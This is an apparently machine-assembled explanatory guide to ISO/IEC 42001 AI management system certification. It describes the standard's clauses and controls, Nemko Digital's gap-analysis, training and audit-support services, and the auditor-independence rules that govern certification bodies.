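# Nemko Digital's services for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard

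## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and who Nemko Digital is

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, and organisations that meet its requirements can obtain a certificate. Nemko Digital, an Amsterdam company within the Norwegian testing and certification group Nemko, sells gap analyses, advice, training and support around the audit to organisations that want to be certified.

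The standard sets requirements for an AI management system (AIMS), the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. Many companies already run management systems for quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001), and ISO/IEC 42001 shares those standards' clause numbers and much of their wording. ISO calls this common framework the "harmonized structure", which is unrelated to "harmonised standards" in EU law.

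National and regional bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it, and CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) on 13 March 2026. Buyers in different countries therefore face the same requirements, though the legal weight of those requirements may differ.

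### What the certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine how an organisation governs AI, not how well a model or product performs. Suprema, a maker of biometric access-control products, obtained a certificate in 2026 that covers the AI in its BioStation and BioEntry series and its BioStar platform. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* that the audit looked at policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices. A hospital that buys a reader from either series can learn from the certificate that Suprema has a system for managing its AI, but not how often the reader admits the wrong person.

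Individuals cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, even a sole trader can have only a management system certified, not their personal competence. Someone who completes a course on the standard may receive a certificate of attendance or a training qualification, but neither is ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

### Clauses 4 to 10

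The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Nemko Digital's *Introduction to AI and Data ISO Standards* (2026), a set of webinar slides, presents them as a plan-do-check-act cycle. Roughly, clauses 4 to 7 cover planning, clause 8 covers carrying out the plan, clause 9 covers checking the results and clause 10 covers correcting what went wrong. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) says that the numbering does not imply an order of work.

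Under clause 4, the organisation identifies the internal and external issues that affect its AI management, including whether climate change is relevant. It determines its role for each AI system (it may develop one, sell another and only use a third) and decides which outside parties' requirements it will address. The main document it produces is a written scope. This scope matters to anyone relying on another company's certificate, because a company can limit its management system to part of the business, and the requirements then apply only to that part.

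Clause 5 requires top management to establish a documented AI policy that commits to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the AI management system. Top management must also give someone the authority to ensure conformity and report back to them.

Clause 6 contains most of the AI-specific planning. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against them, chooses controls and writes a treatment plan. Designated managers have to approve the plan and the remaining risk. The clause also requires a process for AI system impact assessments, and documented AI objectives that are measurable where practicable. Clause 7 covers resources, evidence that staff are competent, awareness of the AI policy, decisions about communication, and document and version control.

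Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans. It must assess risks and impacts at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes, implement the treatment plan, and keep the results. It must also control relevant products and services from outside suppliers, which would include a model licensed from another company.

Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits at planned intervals and periodic reviews by top management, with records of all three. When the organisation finds that it has not met a requirement (a nonconformity), clause 10 requires it to correct the problem, look for the cause and for similar cases, and check that the fix worked.

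These last two clauses require internal audit, management review and corrective action, but Nemko Digital's *Navigating AI Management*, an introductory guide on the company's website, does not include them in its list of ten "major requirements" of the standard. A company that budgeted from that list would leave out compulsory work.

### Risk assessment and impact assessment

Clause 6 contains two assessments with similar names. In the AI risk assessment, staff identify risks that could help or hinder the organisation's objectives, estimate the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood, and then rank the risks for treatment. In the AI system impact assessment, they must establish how a particular system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved.

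The Bureau of Indian Standards edition requires the organisation to consider consequences for individuals and societies in its risk assessment, as well as harm to the company. The organisation must also take the results of the impact assessment into account when it assesses risk.

Suppose a firm uses a model to rank job applicants. In its impact assessment, the firm would examine which applicants the model might wrongly rank too low and how that would affect them. In its risk assessment, it would then weigh that finding alongside other risks, such as dependence on the model's supplier, and compare each with its risk criteria. The firm has to set its own acceptable error rate, since ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify one, and be able to show that it applied that limit.

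### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A is a reference list of controls, which are measures that maintain or modify risk. It has nine areas.

| Area | Controls | Subject matter |
|---|---:|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities, reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Records of resources generally, data, tools, computing and people |
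| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | The assessment process, its records, effects on individuals and on society |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Responsible development, specification, design records, verification, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation, event logs |
| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | Development data, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User information, outside reports of harm, incident notices, reporting duties |
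| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use, adherence to intended use |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

That makes 38 controls. They serve ten objectives, because the life-cycle area has two.

Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, comes closest to a performance test. It requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for using those measures. The control sets no benchmark or pass mark, so an auditor can find that a company has a sound testing procedure without knowing how its model compares with a competitor's.

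An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It first determines which controls its risks call for, then checks that selection against Annex A for any necessary controls it has missed. It lists the controls it has adopted or left out, with reasons, in a document called the statement of applicability. It can justify excluding a control because the risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no applicable outside requirement demands it. For example, a company that only uses bought-in AI might justify leaving out the control on data management for AI development. An organisation can exclude a control altogether or only for particular AI systems, and it can add controls of its own.

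This freedom does not extend to clauses 4 to 10, and some of their requirements overlap with Annex A. A company that excluded the Annex A control on an impact assessment process would gain little, because clause 6 also requires such a process. For a customer or investor, the statement of applicability is probably more informative than the certificate, since two companies with identical certificates may have adopted different controls.

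Control A.3.3, on reporting concerns, gives an idea of what a single requirement involves. The control itself is one sentence: the organisation must put in place a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system, throughout the system's life cycle. Annex B supplies guidance. The reporting channel should

- offer confidentiality or anonymity, and be open to contractors as well as employees;
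- have qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve reports;
- allow timely escalation to management;
- protect both the people who report and those who investigate from reprisals;
- produce a response within an appropriate time.

A company can use an existing whistleblowing channel for this. An auditor would probably want to see the written procedure, the names of the people who handle reports, proof that contractors know the channel exists, and a record of what happened to any reports. The company decides how many days count as "appropriate", and it does not have to justify departures from the Annex B guidance in its statement of applicability.

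The other controls leave similar room for interpretation. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, calls the standard "light on detail" and a poor fit for organisations that want a complete template. That openness suits a company with its own governance framework. It also creates much of the market for advisers, because someone has to turn a one-sentence control into a working procedure.

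### Adviser, certification body and accreditation body

An organisation can choose to hire an adviser to help build its management system. The adviser may compare current practice with the standard, draft procedures, train staff, or carry out the internal audit that clause 9 requires. An audit that an outside firm performs on the organisation's behalf still counts as internal under the standard's definitions, and it does not lead to a certificate.

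The certification body, a third party separate from the organisation under audit, audits the finished system and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for this work, and ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), adds requirements for those who audit AI management systems. The adviser and the certification body are kept separate because an auditor who had designed the procedures would be auditing their own work.

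A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or COFRAC in France, oversees certification bodies. Its accreditation is a formal finding that a certification body is competent and impartial for a named standard, so accreditation to certify information security systems does not extend to AI management systems. *ISO 42001 explained*, published by DQS, which itself sells certification, describes accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 as still being set up. A buyer should therefore check that the certificate's issuer is accredited for that standard.

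### Nemko and its Amsterdam company

The Norwegian state founded Nemko in 1933 as Norges Elektriske Materiellkontroll to carry out compulsory safety testing of electrical equipment. Norway replaced the compulsory scheme with European product-safety directives as it prepared to join the European Economic Area. Nemko became a self-owned foundation in 1991 according to the webinar slides, or 1990 according to its longer company history. The group now has more than 850 employees and about 7,000 customers, and its services include product testing and management system certification.

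The foundation is at the top of the group, above Nemko Group AS, a Norwegian company (registration number 974404532) that Nemko's website terms describe as the parent of subsidiaries and affiliates around the world. Two company-data profiles are consistent with this structure. *Stiftelsen Norges Elektriske Materiellkontroll Nemko* shows the foundation holding all 50 ordinary shares in a company, and *Nemko Group AS* shows that Nemko Group AS has a single corporate owner, which holds all 50 of its shares.

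Nemko set up Nemko Digital in 2024 to bring its AI services together. In August, Nemko's *AI assurance services for Digital Trust* (2024) announced that the company had been incorporated in the Netherlands. Liza's *Information about Nemko Digital*, a Dutch company-data page, gives the founding date as 21 June 2024, the Dutch trade register number as 94208972 and the main activity as management consultancy. It lists no employees and negative equity of 436,402 for 2024, the company's first, partial year. Enterprise League's *Nemko Digital*, a business directory entry with the same Amsterdam address, lists 10 to 20 staff. The register data may be incomplete, or another group company may employ the consultants, so a client can reasonably ask which company is responsible for the work.

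Nemko Digital advertises the services of an adviser for ISO/IEC 42001. Its *AI Trust* brochure offers training, improvements to particular processes and full implementation of a management system, and the webinar slides include liaison with certification bodies. But *Navigating AI Management* also says the company has "expertise in testing, inspection, and certification services", which is the wider group's business. A buyer cannot tell from the Nemko name alone whether they are dealing with an adviser or a certifier.

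The Dutch company probably sells the ISO/IEC 42001 services, but the guide that advertises them does not name the contracting company. Nemko's general service requirements define "Nemko" as whichever group company is party to the customer's agreement, and separate requirements cover management system certification. The quotation should therefore include the full legal name and registration number of the company that will sign, and specify whether it is selling advice or certification.

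## Preparing for the audit: gap analysis, implementation help and training

Nemko Digital's January 2026 webinar slides divide its help with ISO/IEC 42001 into five numbered services: training, gap analysis, strengthening existing processes, full deployment of a management system, and support around the audit. Few companies need all five, because strengthening existing processes and deploying a full system are largely alternatives. The slides give no fees, so a buyer has to compare quotations.

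### The five services

**Training** consists of e-learning, custom programmes, workshops on the standard for leaders and teams, and sessions on subjects such as risk and bias. The client gains knowledge but no working documents. Training is most useful before a company decides whether to seek certification, or when its managers do not see why AI needs separate treatment. In Nemko Digital's *Mastering Digital ISO Standards for AI and Data Webinar Transcript*, technical director Pepijn van der Laan warns against assuming that existing processes, such as those for ISO 9001, will always work for AI.

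The **gap analysis** ends in a readiness report with recommendations. It suits a company that has policies and controls but cannot tell which of them meet the standard. A company with experienced internal auditors could do much of this work itself. If a company has no AI governance, it may pay for a long list that mostly restates the standard, and a short review would be more useful.

Consultants strengthen existing processes in particular areas, such as incident response, data traceability or monitoring. This makes most sense after a gap analysis, because the list of gaps defines the work and lets the client get quotes from other advisers. The contract should specify whether the client will receive finished procedures or only advice on writing them.

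**Full deployment** covers the whole management system, including risk management, impact assessments, monitoring and help getting staff to adopt it. It is probably the most expensive service and suits a company that has no management system and few people to build one. The client's managers must still set the AI policy and approve the remaining risk. In a May 2025 webinar, published as Nemko Digital's *ISO 42001 AI Certification Transcript*, the consultant Gurunandan Savnal names the leadership structure and the risk and impact assessments as the hardest parts. A client that leaves those to consultants may end up with procedures its own staff cannot explain to an auditor.

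**Certification and audit support** includes a pre-certification internal audit, preparation of documents and risk registers, contact with the certification body, and monitoring afterwards. The standard requires an internal audit, so a company without a qualified internal auditor would have to buy the audit. It also requires internal auditors to be impartial, so a client that has already bought implementation help should ask for an auditor who did not work on it. None of the five services includes issuing the certificate, although Savnal referred to Nemko as a certification body in the May 2025 webinar.

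Nemko Digital also helps clients choose software for collecting evidence. Van der Laan argues that conventional compliance software does not always suit AI, and that evidence becomes hard to manage across many systems. A company with one or two AI systems can probably keep its records in the tools it already has.

Buyers should ask who will do the work. The January slides list Savnal, who presented the standard in both webinars, under another firm, PeopleSys Consulting. Bas Overtoom, Nemko Digital's business development director, told the May 2025 audience that the company's expertise was in preparing clients for certification, and singled out Savnal's. Nemko Digital also has qualified people of its own. The slides for its *Scaling AI with a Risk-Based Control Framework* (2026) describe van der Laan and his colleague Alicja Halbryt as ISO 42001 lead auditors.

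### The gap-analysis project

The gap analysis has three steps.

1. **Situational analysis (one to two weeks).** The consultants and the client agree on how things stand now and how far the client wants to go.
2. **Gap assessment (two to three weeks).** The consultants compare current practice with the standard and produce a list of gaps and points for improvement.
3. **Activation plan (one to two weeks).** The client receives recommendations for immediate action and a high-level roadmap.

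That makes four to seven weeks in total, though van der Laan said the pace depends on scope and complexity. At the end, the client has a plan but still has to close the gaps. The slide also shows awareness training, a technical assessment and carrying out improvements, with labels for optional and out-of-scope work. The quotation should specify which of these the price includes.

A good gap list separates requirements from guidance, and the webinar material does not always do so. Nemko Digital's *ISO 42001 AI Certification* (2025), a report on the May webinar, lists implementing "the 38 controls" as one of its seven steps, although an organisation can leave out controls it does not need. In January 2026 Savnal described Annex B as mandatory, but it is guidance. A client that followed either statement literally could pay to close gaps that do not prevent certification. The client should ask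 the consultants which clause or control is behind each gap.

Van der Laan suggested planning on three to six months for the whole route to certification from a reasonable starting point, and longer for a company starting from zero. The fastest case Savnal had seen took three months, at a very large company. If these figures include the gap analysis, a seven-week analysis would leave a company on a three-month schedule about six weeks to close its gaps, run an internal audit and hold a management review. Savnal had also advised companies in May 2025 to sustain their new practices for a period before applying. Three months therefore looks realistic only for a company whose existing system already meets most of the standard's requirements.

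Companies can reduce the initial effort by limiting the scope. Van der Laan suggested certifying one part of an organisation first, if that helps the organisation qualify for tenders, and adding slower departments later. Savnal said that group certification costs less for large groups and is easiest where their companies have similar activities. Savnal also recommended a three-year plan with an audit every year, so the budget should also cover the years after certification.

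### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has 400 employees and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security. Its data team has trained a model on ten years of hiring records, and recruiters use the model's rankings to decide whom to interview. The firm now wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers recruitment.

The firm can reuse a good deal. It already controls its documents, audits itself, holds management reviews and corrects nonconformities, and Savnal said that companies can "piggyback" on such processes. But its security controls only protect the hiring records from theft and tampering. Nobody has checked whether those records are a sound basis for ranking people. A gap assessment might include these three findings:

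| Gap | Control | Remedy | Evidence an auditor would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has assessed risks to its data, but not the effects of a wrong ranking on applicants | A.5.4, impact on individuals and groups | Recruiters, lawyers and data staff assess which applicants the model may rank too low and how that would harm them | The dated assessment, the names of those who took part, and the entry in the risk register that uses the result |
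| The firm has no quality criteria for its hiring records | A.7.4, data quality | The data team writes criteria for accuracy, completeness and representativeness, then tests the training data against them | The criteria, the test results, and a record of what staff did about data that failed |
| IT staff monitor uptime and access, but not the rankings | A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Recruiters review a sample of rankings each month and compare interview rates between groups, with a limit that triggers an investigation | The monthly reports, and the records of any investigation |

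The activation plan should probably start with the impact assessment, because its results feed into the risk assessment and would help recruiters decide which groups to compare each month. Monitoring may take the longest, because three monthly reports take three months even with consulting help, while the data team could write its quality criteria in a week.

This firm would have little use for full deployment because its own staff could close the three gaps. They might need a few days of outside help with the impact assessment, which is the least familiar task for a security team.

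Many potential clients are in a similar position. In a poll during the January 2026 webinar, about 70% of respondents reported an ISO 9001 certificate, almost 40% an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and 5% an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The respondents had chosen to attend a webinar on ISO standards, so the figures are weak evidence about companies in general.

### Training and personal certificates

Nemko Digital's general curriculum, as described in Nemko Digital's *Trainings & Workshops*, has five blocks:

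- the fundamentals of AI and AI policy;
- regulation, mainly the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST;
- governance, including risk management, data management, roles and suppliers;
- standards, including ISO/IEC 42001;
- ethics, taught through real cases.

The standards block also covers subjects other than ISO/IEC 42001, so a company preparing for an audit should ask how many hours are spent on the standard. Alternatively, it should order one of the tailored workshops that Nemko Digital offers for leaders, managers and technical teams (*AI Management Systems*).

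A company that is still deciding whether to adopt the standard needs less help. About 80% of poll respondents in the May 2025 webinar were only exploring ISO/IEC 42001, and Overtoom suggested a leadership awareness session as a first step. In a report on a February 2025 webinar, Nemko Digital (2025) also invited participants to a free members' area that includes recordings of earlier sessions.

The only training price Nemko Digital has made public comes from a competition. At the January 2026 webinar, the company invited organisations to apply for a free three-hour remote session for five to ten people, with its experts choosing two winners. *Win a Free ISO/IEC 42001 Training* values each session at €3,500, or €350 per person for a team of ten and €700 for a team of five. This is a promotional valuation, and the price of an ordinary booking may differ.

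Three hours is enough to explain the clauses, the difference between a risk assessment and an impact assessment, and the statement of applicability. A team could also discuss which part of the business to certify. Overtoom presented the session as a way to learn about the standard and judge how relevant it is. Participants would not have time to write an impact assessment or practise an audit, and the offer includes no exam or personal certificate.

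Lead implementer courses go much further. PECB, which certifies individuals, offers an *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Implementer* course with four days of teaching and an exam on the fifth. Participants learn to plan, run and improve an AI management system and to prepare for the certification audit. According to the training provider Digicomp's course page, *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Implementer*, the open-book exam lasts three hours and has 80 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 70%.

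In addition to passing the exam, PECB's lead implementer credential requires five years of professional experience, at least two of them in AI, and 300 hours of project work. A candidate who passes with no experience can apply only for the "Provisional Implementer" credential. An employer or client should therefore check the level on a consultant's certificate. UKAS has accredited PECB's lead implementer and lead auditor certifications since 18 August 2026 (PECB, 2026).

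Lead auditor courses teach people to audit a management system rather than build one. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System Auditor/Lead Auditor Training* covers internal, supplier and certification audits. It would suit an employee who will run internal audits and already knows the standard.

Global Knowledge's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System Lead Implementor (PECB Certified)* and *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System Foundation (PECB Certified)* give prices for classroom courses in Belgium. The hourly figures below count the full course day, including breaks.

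| Training | Length | Price per person | Price per person per hour | Exam |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nemko Digital session, team of ten | 3 hours | €350 | €117 | None mentioned |
| PECB foundation course | 2 days | €1,295 excluding VAT | €81 | Included |
| PECB lead implementer course | 4 days | €2,795 excluding VAT | €87 | Included |

The lead implementer course for one employee costs less, before VAT, than the stated value of one Nemko Digital session. The course is probably the better purchase if that employee will run the management system, while the team session makes more sense if ten managers need to agree on whether to start.

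Nemko Digital's published curriculum includes no lead implementer or lead auditor course. In February 2025 the company announced a four-hour online course "with certification" for that April, but did not explain what the certificate would show or whether there would be an exam. Given the course's length, the certificate was probably closer to a certificate of completion than to PECB's credentials.

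### Evidence of results

There appears to be no published example of a named client that obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate after Nemko Digital's help. The company dates only from 2024 and some clients may want confidentiality, so it may have had successes that were not published. A buyer therefore has to ask for references.

The most detailed account of Nemko Digital's work is the company's own *A GenAI Control Framework for a Dutch Government Body*. The unnamed client tells large companies in advance how laws and regulations would apply to their plans. It had tested generative AI for drafting reports on whether a request meets the formal requirements and for finding relevant clauses and case law. The pilots went well, but the organisation had no agreed way to judge the risks, and no one was clearly responsible for deciding whether to go live.

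Nemko Digital's consultants started with a catalogue of 87 AI risks, adapted from one by IBM, and found that about 40 were relevant. They scored the likelihood and impact of each, taking existing controls into account, and classed roughly a third as significant. They then narrowed more than 150 possible controls to 39 new or updated ones. The count of more than 150 probably includes some measures many times, since a chart in the June 2026 slides has only 19 types of control, but the number of risks against each type adds up to 169. User instructions applied to the most risks (22), followed by testing and monitoring (20 each).

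The consultants also assigned responsibilities. For example, the business owner accepts the remaining risk in most cases, and the technical lead is accountable for monitoring the model. In the June 2026 webinar, van der Laan, speaking for Nemko Digital, said the client had since put the application into production.

This experience is relevant because ISO/IEC 42001 calls for the same kind of work. But the project produced a control framework for one generative AI application, not a management system. The only public account comes from Nemko Digital, which sold the service, and it does not mention an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. No certification auditor is known to have examined the result.

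The other evidence is weaker. On a longer web page also titled *AI Management Systems*, Nemko Digital quotes the chief AI officer of an unnamed financial services company, who praises a framework that meets "ISO/IEC 42001 requirements" but does not say that the company obtained a certificate. Nemko Digital also claims on this page that 78% of organisations lack structured AI management and that AI projects with management systems have a success rate 3.5 times higher. It does not define success or give a source for either figure, so buyers have no basis for relying on them.

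Savnal has spoken of implementing the standard for several large organisations without naming them or saying whether the work was for Nemko Digital. Nemko Digital's *AI Governance at Scale* names a major client, Samsung, but for the AI Trust Mark, which is Nemko's own mark for individual AI systems.

A named client is more useful evidence. DNV, for example, announced that the consultancy Metyis was its first customer in the Netherlands to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so anyone can ask Metyis what the certificate covers. Before signing for implementation or audit support, a buyer should ask Nemko Digital to name at least one client that can be checked in the same way, along with the certification body, the scope of the certificate and the consultants who did the work.

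## Choosing who audits and certifies: Nemko's status and the independence rules

ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, the two standards for certification bodies, govern how a certification audit runs and who may carry it out. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 form from NABCB, India's accreditation authority for certification bodies, reproduces clauses from both.

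### The certification audit

The client first submits an application that describes the scope it wants certified, its sites and its outsourced processes, and discloses any consultancy it has received on the management system. The certification body checks that it is competent to do the audit and looks for threats to its impartiality, then accepts or declines the application.

The scope must include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the statement of applicability must reflect that scope. A company can certify one department, but it would struggle to justify leaving out the riskiest part of that department's AI work. The company must declare any confidential material, such as source code or raw data, that it will not show the auditors. If the auditors cannot audit adequately without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

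Certification bodies calculate the length of the audit under rules in ISO/IEC 42006 and must record their reasons. If one quotation is for a much shorter audit than the others, the buyer should ask for the calculation.

Some certifiers also require a management system to have been in operation for some time before they certify it. Nemko's *Management System Certification*, which describes the group's certification services for other standards, requires a system to have been running for at least three months, with documented internal audits and management reviews. A buyer should ask any ISO/IEC 42001 certifier whether it has a similar requirement.

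At stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note for its clients, also includes the choice of controls and the system's dependencies on activities outside the scope in this review. The auditors report any concerns that could become nonconformities at stage 2, and the certification body can postpone or cancel that stage. The hiring firm in the earlier example would probably learn at stage 1 that it could not pass without an impact assessment.

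At stage 2, the auditors check whether staff follow the system. They interview people, watch them work and read records. The hiring firm would have to show that its recruiters had reviewed the model's rankings each month. Auditors see only a sample of the evidence, and they must tell the client so at the closing meeting.

The auditors record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, but they must not suggest its cause or a solution. The client has to work out both, which is one reason to keep an adviser available after stage 2. A major nonconformity is one that undermines the system's ability to achieve its intended results. The certification body must verify its correction before granting the certificate, and must repeat stage 2 if it cannot do so within six months of the end of that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it can accept a plan for correcting it.

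People who did not carry out the audit then make the certification decision. The client can appeal, and Nemko's rules for its own certificates allow three weeks after the client receives the written decision.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and the second follows about a year later. Both are narrower than the initial audit, but each must cover internal audits, management review, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. The recertification audit covers the whole system again. If the certificate expires before recertification is complete, the certification body has six months to finish the outstanding work and restore it. After that, the client needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

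Clients receive the auditors' names in advance and can object to them. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI systems for at least one. Team leaders need experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, lets certification bodies count three information security audits instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. Clients may want to ask how many AI management systems the proposed leader has audited.

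### Does any Nemko company certify to ISO/IEC 42001?

There is no public evidence that one does, although the record has gaps. The group's main certifier in Norway is Nemko Scandinavia AS. Norsk Akkreditering's *Accreditation scope for MSYS 001 Nemko Scandinavia AS*, the national authority's register entry, covers the following standards in a copy of 30 March 2026:

- ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 13485 (medical devices);
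- ISO 14001 (environment) and ISO 50001 (energy);
- ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy);
- ISO 22301 (business continuity), ISO 22000 (food safety) and ISO 45001 (occupational health and safety).

The entry does not list ISO/IEC 42001 under its international number or its Norwegian designation, *NS-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (Standards Norway, 2026).

Norsk Akkreditering may have extended the accreditation since March, but Nemko would presumably advertise a new certification service. ISO/IEC 42001 is missing from the certifications listed in Nemko's *ISO Certification Services from a Trusted Global Partner*, in a copy of 5 September 2026, and from those listed on its management system certification page, in a copy of 22 October.

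A Norwegian register entry cannot rule out a certifier elsewhere in the Nemko group. Nemko's *Accreditations* lists 15 authorities that have accredited or recognised Nemko companies, but does not show which management system standards each accreditation or recognition covers. Two of them, Accredia in Italy and ANAB in the United States, have accredited other companies for ISO/IEC 42001, so their registers are sensible places to look for a Nemko company. The Dutch authority, Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), is not among the 15, so Nemko Digital, an Amsterdam company, is unlikely to be an accredited certifier. A company can also issue certificates without accreditation, in which case no accreditation register would list it.

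Nemko Digital's wording is inconsistent. In the January 2026 slides, it calls its work "ISO Readiness" and offers to "liaise with certification bodies and auditors", which suggests that someone else issues the certificate. In an October 2026 copy of its AI governance page, however, the company offers to "implement and certify" a client's management system. Further down the same page, in answer to a question about certification, it says it helps clients assess their readiness, put processes and controls in place and "prepare for certification".

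The second description is much more likely to be accurate. It fits the slides and the Nemko Digital report on the May 2025 webinar, which lists implementation support and a readiness assessment but not issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. "Certify" is probably loose wording for helping a client obtain a certificate. Savnal called Nemko a certification body in that webinar, which is true of the group for other standards. Nemko's *The first certification of AI granted* may also cause confusion, but it concerns the AI Trust Mark.

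### The independence rules

If one company did both jobs for the same client, it would break the rules for certification bodies. These are the main ones:

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, 5.2.5 | A certification body, and any company it controls, may not offer management system consultancy |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, 5.2.6 | They may not offer internal audits to clients the body certifies |
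| ISO/IEC 17021-1, 5.2.7 | Consultancy by a related company is a significant threat to impartiality |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, 5.2.8 | A certification body may not outsource audits to a consultancy |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, 5.2.9 | A certification body may not market its work as linked with a consultancy's |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, 5.2.10 | People who advised a client may not take part in certifying it |
| ISO/IEC 42006, 5.2.2.1 | A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk |
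| ISO/IEC 42006, 5.2.2.3 | It may not give them company-specific advice, recommend specific solutions or do their internal audits |

Under clauses 5.2.6, 5.2.7 and 5.2.10 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body waits at least two years after the internal audits or consultancy ended before it certifies the system or lets the person who did that work take part in certifying it. The standard calls this a "recognized mitigation". For a related company, that wording seems to allow other safeguards, but the certification body would have to document how they reduce the threat to its impartiality. If the threat remains unacceptable, it must refuse to certify.

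ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter in places. It bars a certification body from auditing a system on which it did internal audits, sets no interval after which the ban ends, and forbids avoiding the ban by calling the internal audits an "inspection" or "assessment". It also prohibits all outsourcing for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so an accredited certifier could not pass the audit to an unaccredited Nemko company, though it may still contract individual auditors.

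Certification body staff may teach publicly available courses, provided they give only generic, public information. The permitted examples do not include in-house courses or courses designed for one client. Before the audit, a certification body may also assess the client, but only to settle the scope of the audit and whether the client is ready for it. For instance, it could report that the client has no impact assessment, but could not advise the client on how to write one.

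The certifier DNV, for example, says in *The 8 steps to certification* that it cannot help clients implement a management system, but that it offers them training and a self-assessment tool. With these, a company with capable staff may be able to prepare without a separate adviser.

### Three possible arrangements

**Nemko Digital advises and an outside body certifies.** This is the simplest arrangement and the one described in Nemko Digital's slides. The client names Nemko Digital in its application and does not have to wait two years, provided Nemko Digital and the certifier have no relationship that threatens impartiality. A referral commission could be such a relationship, so the client should ask whether either company pays one. The client should also be wary of any suggestion that using Nemko Digital makes certification by a particular body "simpler, easier, faster or less expensive",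 because certifiers may not make such claims and must act against consultancies that do.

The rules also apply to individuals. Van der Laan, Halbryt and Savnal all have lead auditor qualifications, which do not stop them from advising clients. But if one of them advised a client and also worked for its certification body, that person could not take part in the client's audit, normally for at least two years after the advice ended.

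Nemko Digital advises, and a sister company certifies. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body controls another company if it owns most of that company, has a majority on its board, or has documented authority over it within a group. If a Nemko certifier controlled Nemko Digital, clause 5.2.5 would bar Nemko Digital from selling management system consultancy to anyone.

A shared parent is not on that list, so if the two companies are just subsidiaries of Nemko Group AS, as seems likely, clause 5.2.7 on related companies would apply instead. A client whose consultancy ended in March 2027 should then expect to wait until March 2029 for a certificate from the sister company. The phrase "implement and certify" would also be a problem under the marketing rule, because it would link the adviser's work with the certifier's.

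This case is hypothetical for ISO/IEC 42001 unless a Nemko company starts to certify against it. It could already arise for ISO/IEC 27001, because Nemko Digital also offers readiness help for that standard, according to its slides, and Nemko Scandinavia is accredited to certify against it. A company that wants its information security certificate from Nemko Scandinavia should therefore get readiness help elsewhere.

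Existing Nemko Scandinavia clients should also be careful about hiring Nemko Digital to add AI to their information security systems. The consultants might rewrite shared procedures, such as document control or internal audit, that Nemko Scandinavia later has to audit. Whether that counts as consultancy on the certified system probably depends on the details, so the client should ask Nemko Scandinavia for a written answer before the work starts.

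**If a Nemko company only certifies**, independence is much less of a problem, and the main question is whether the company is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. It could point out opportunities for improvement during the audit, but the client would need to get its gap analysis, tailored training and internal audits from its own staff or an unrelated firm.

### Accredited alternatives

Buyers do not have to wait for Nemko, because several large certifiers are already accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. DQS describes this accreditation as still being set up, which is out of date for those certifiers.

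BSI, a British standards and certification company, has accreditation from three authorities. It announced the first, from the Dutch RvA, on 9 December 2024 (BSI, 2024), then added UKAS on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025) and ANAB on 10 March 2026 (BSI, 2026). DNV has had RvA accreditation since December 2024. TÜV NORD, a German group, received its UKAS and RvA accreditations at a ceremony on 30 January 2026. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) reported accreditation from Accredia on 13 July 2026.

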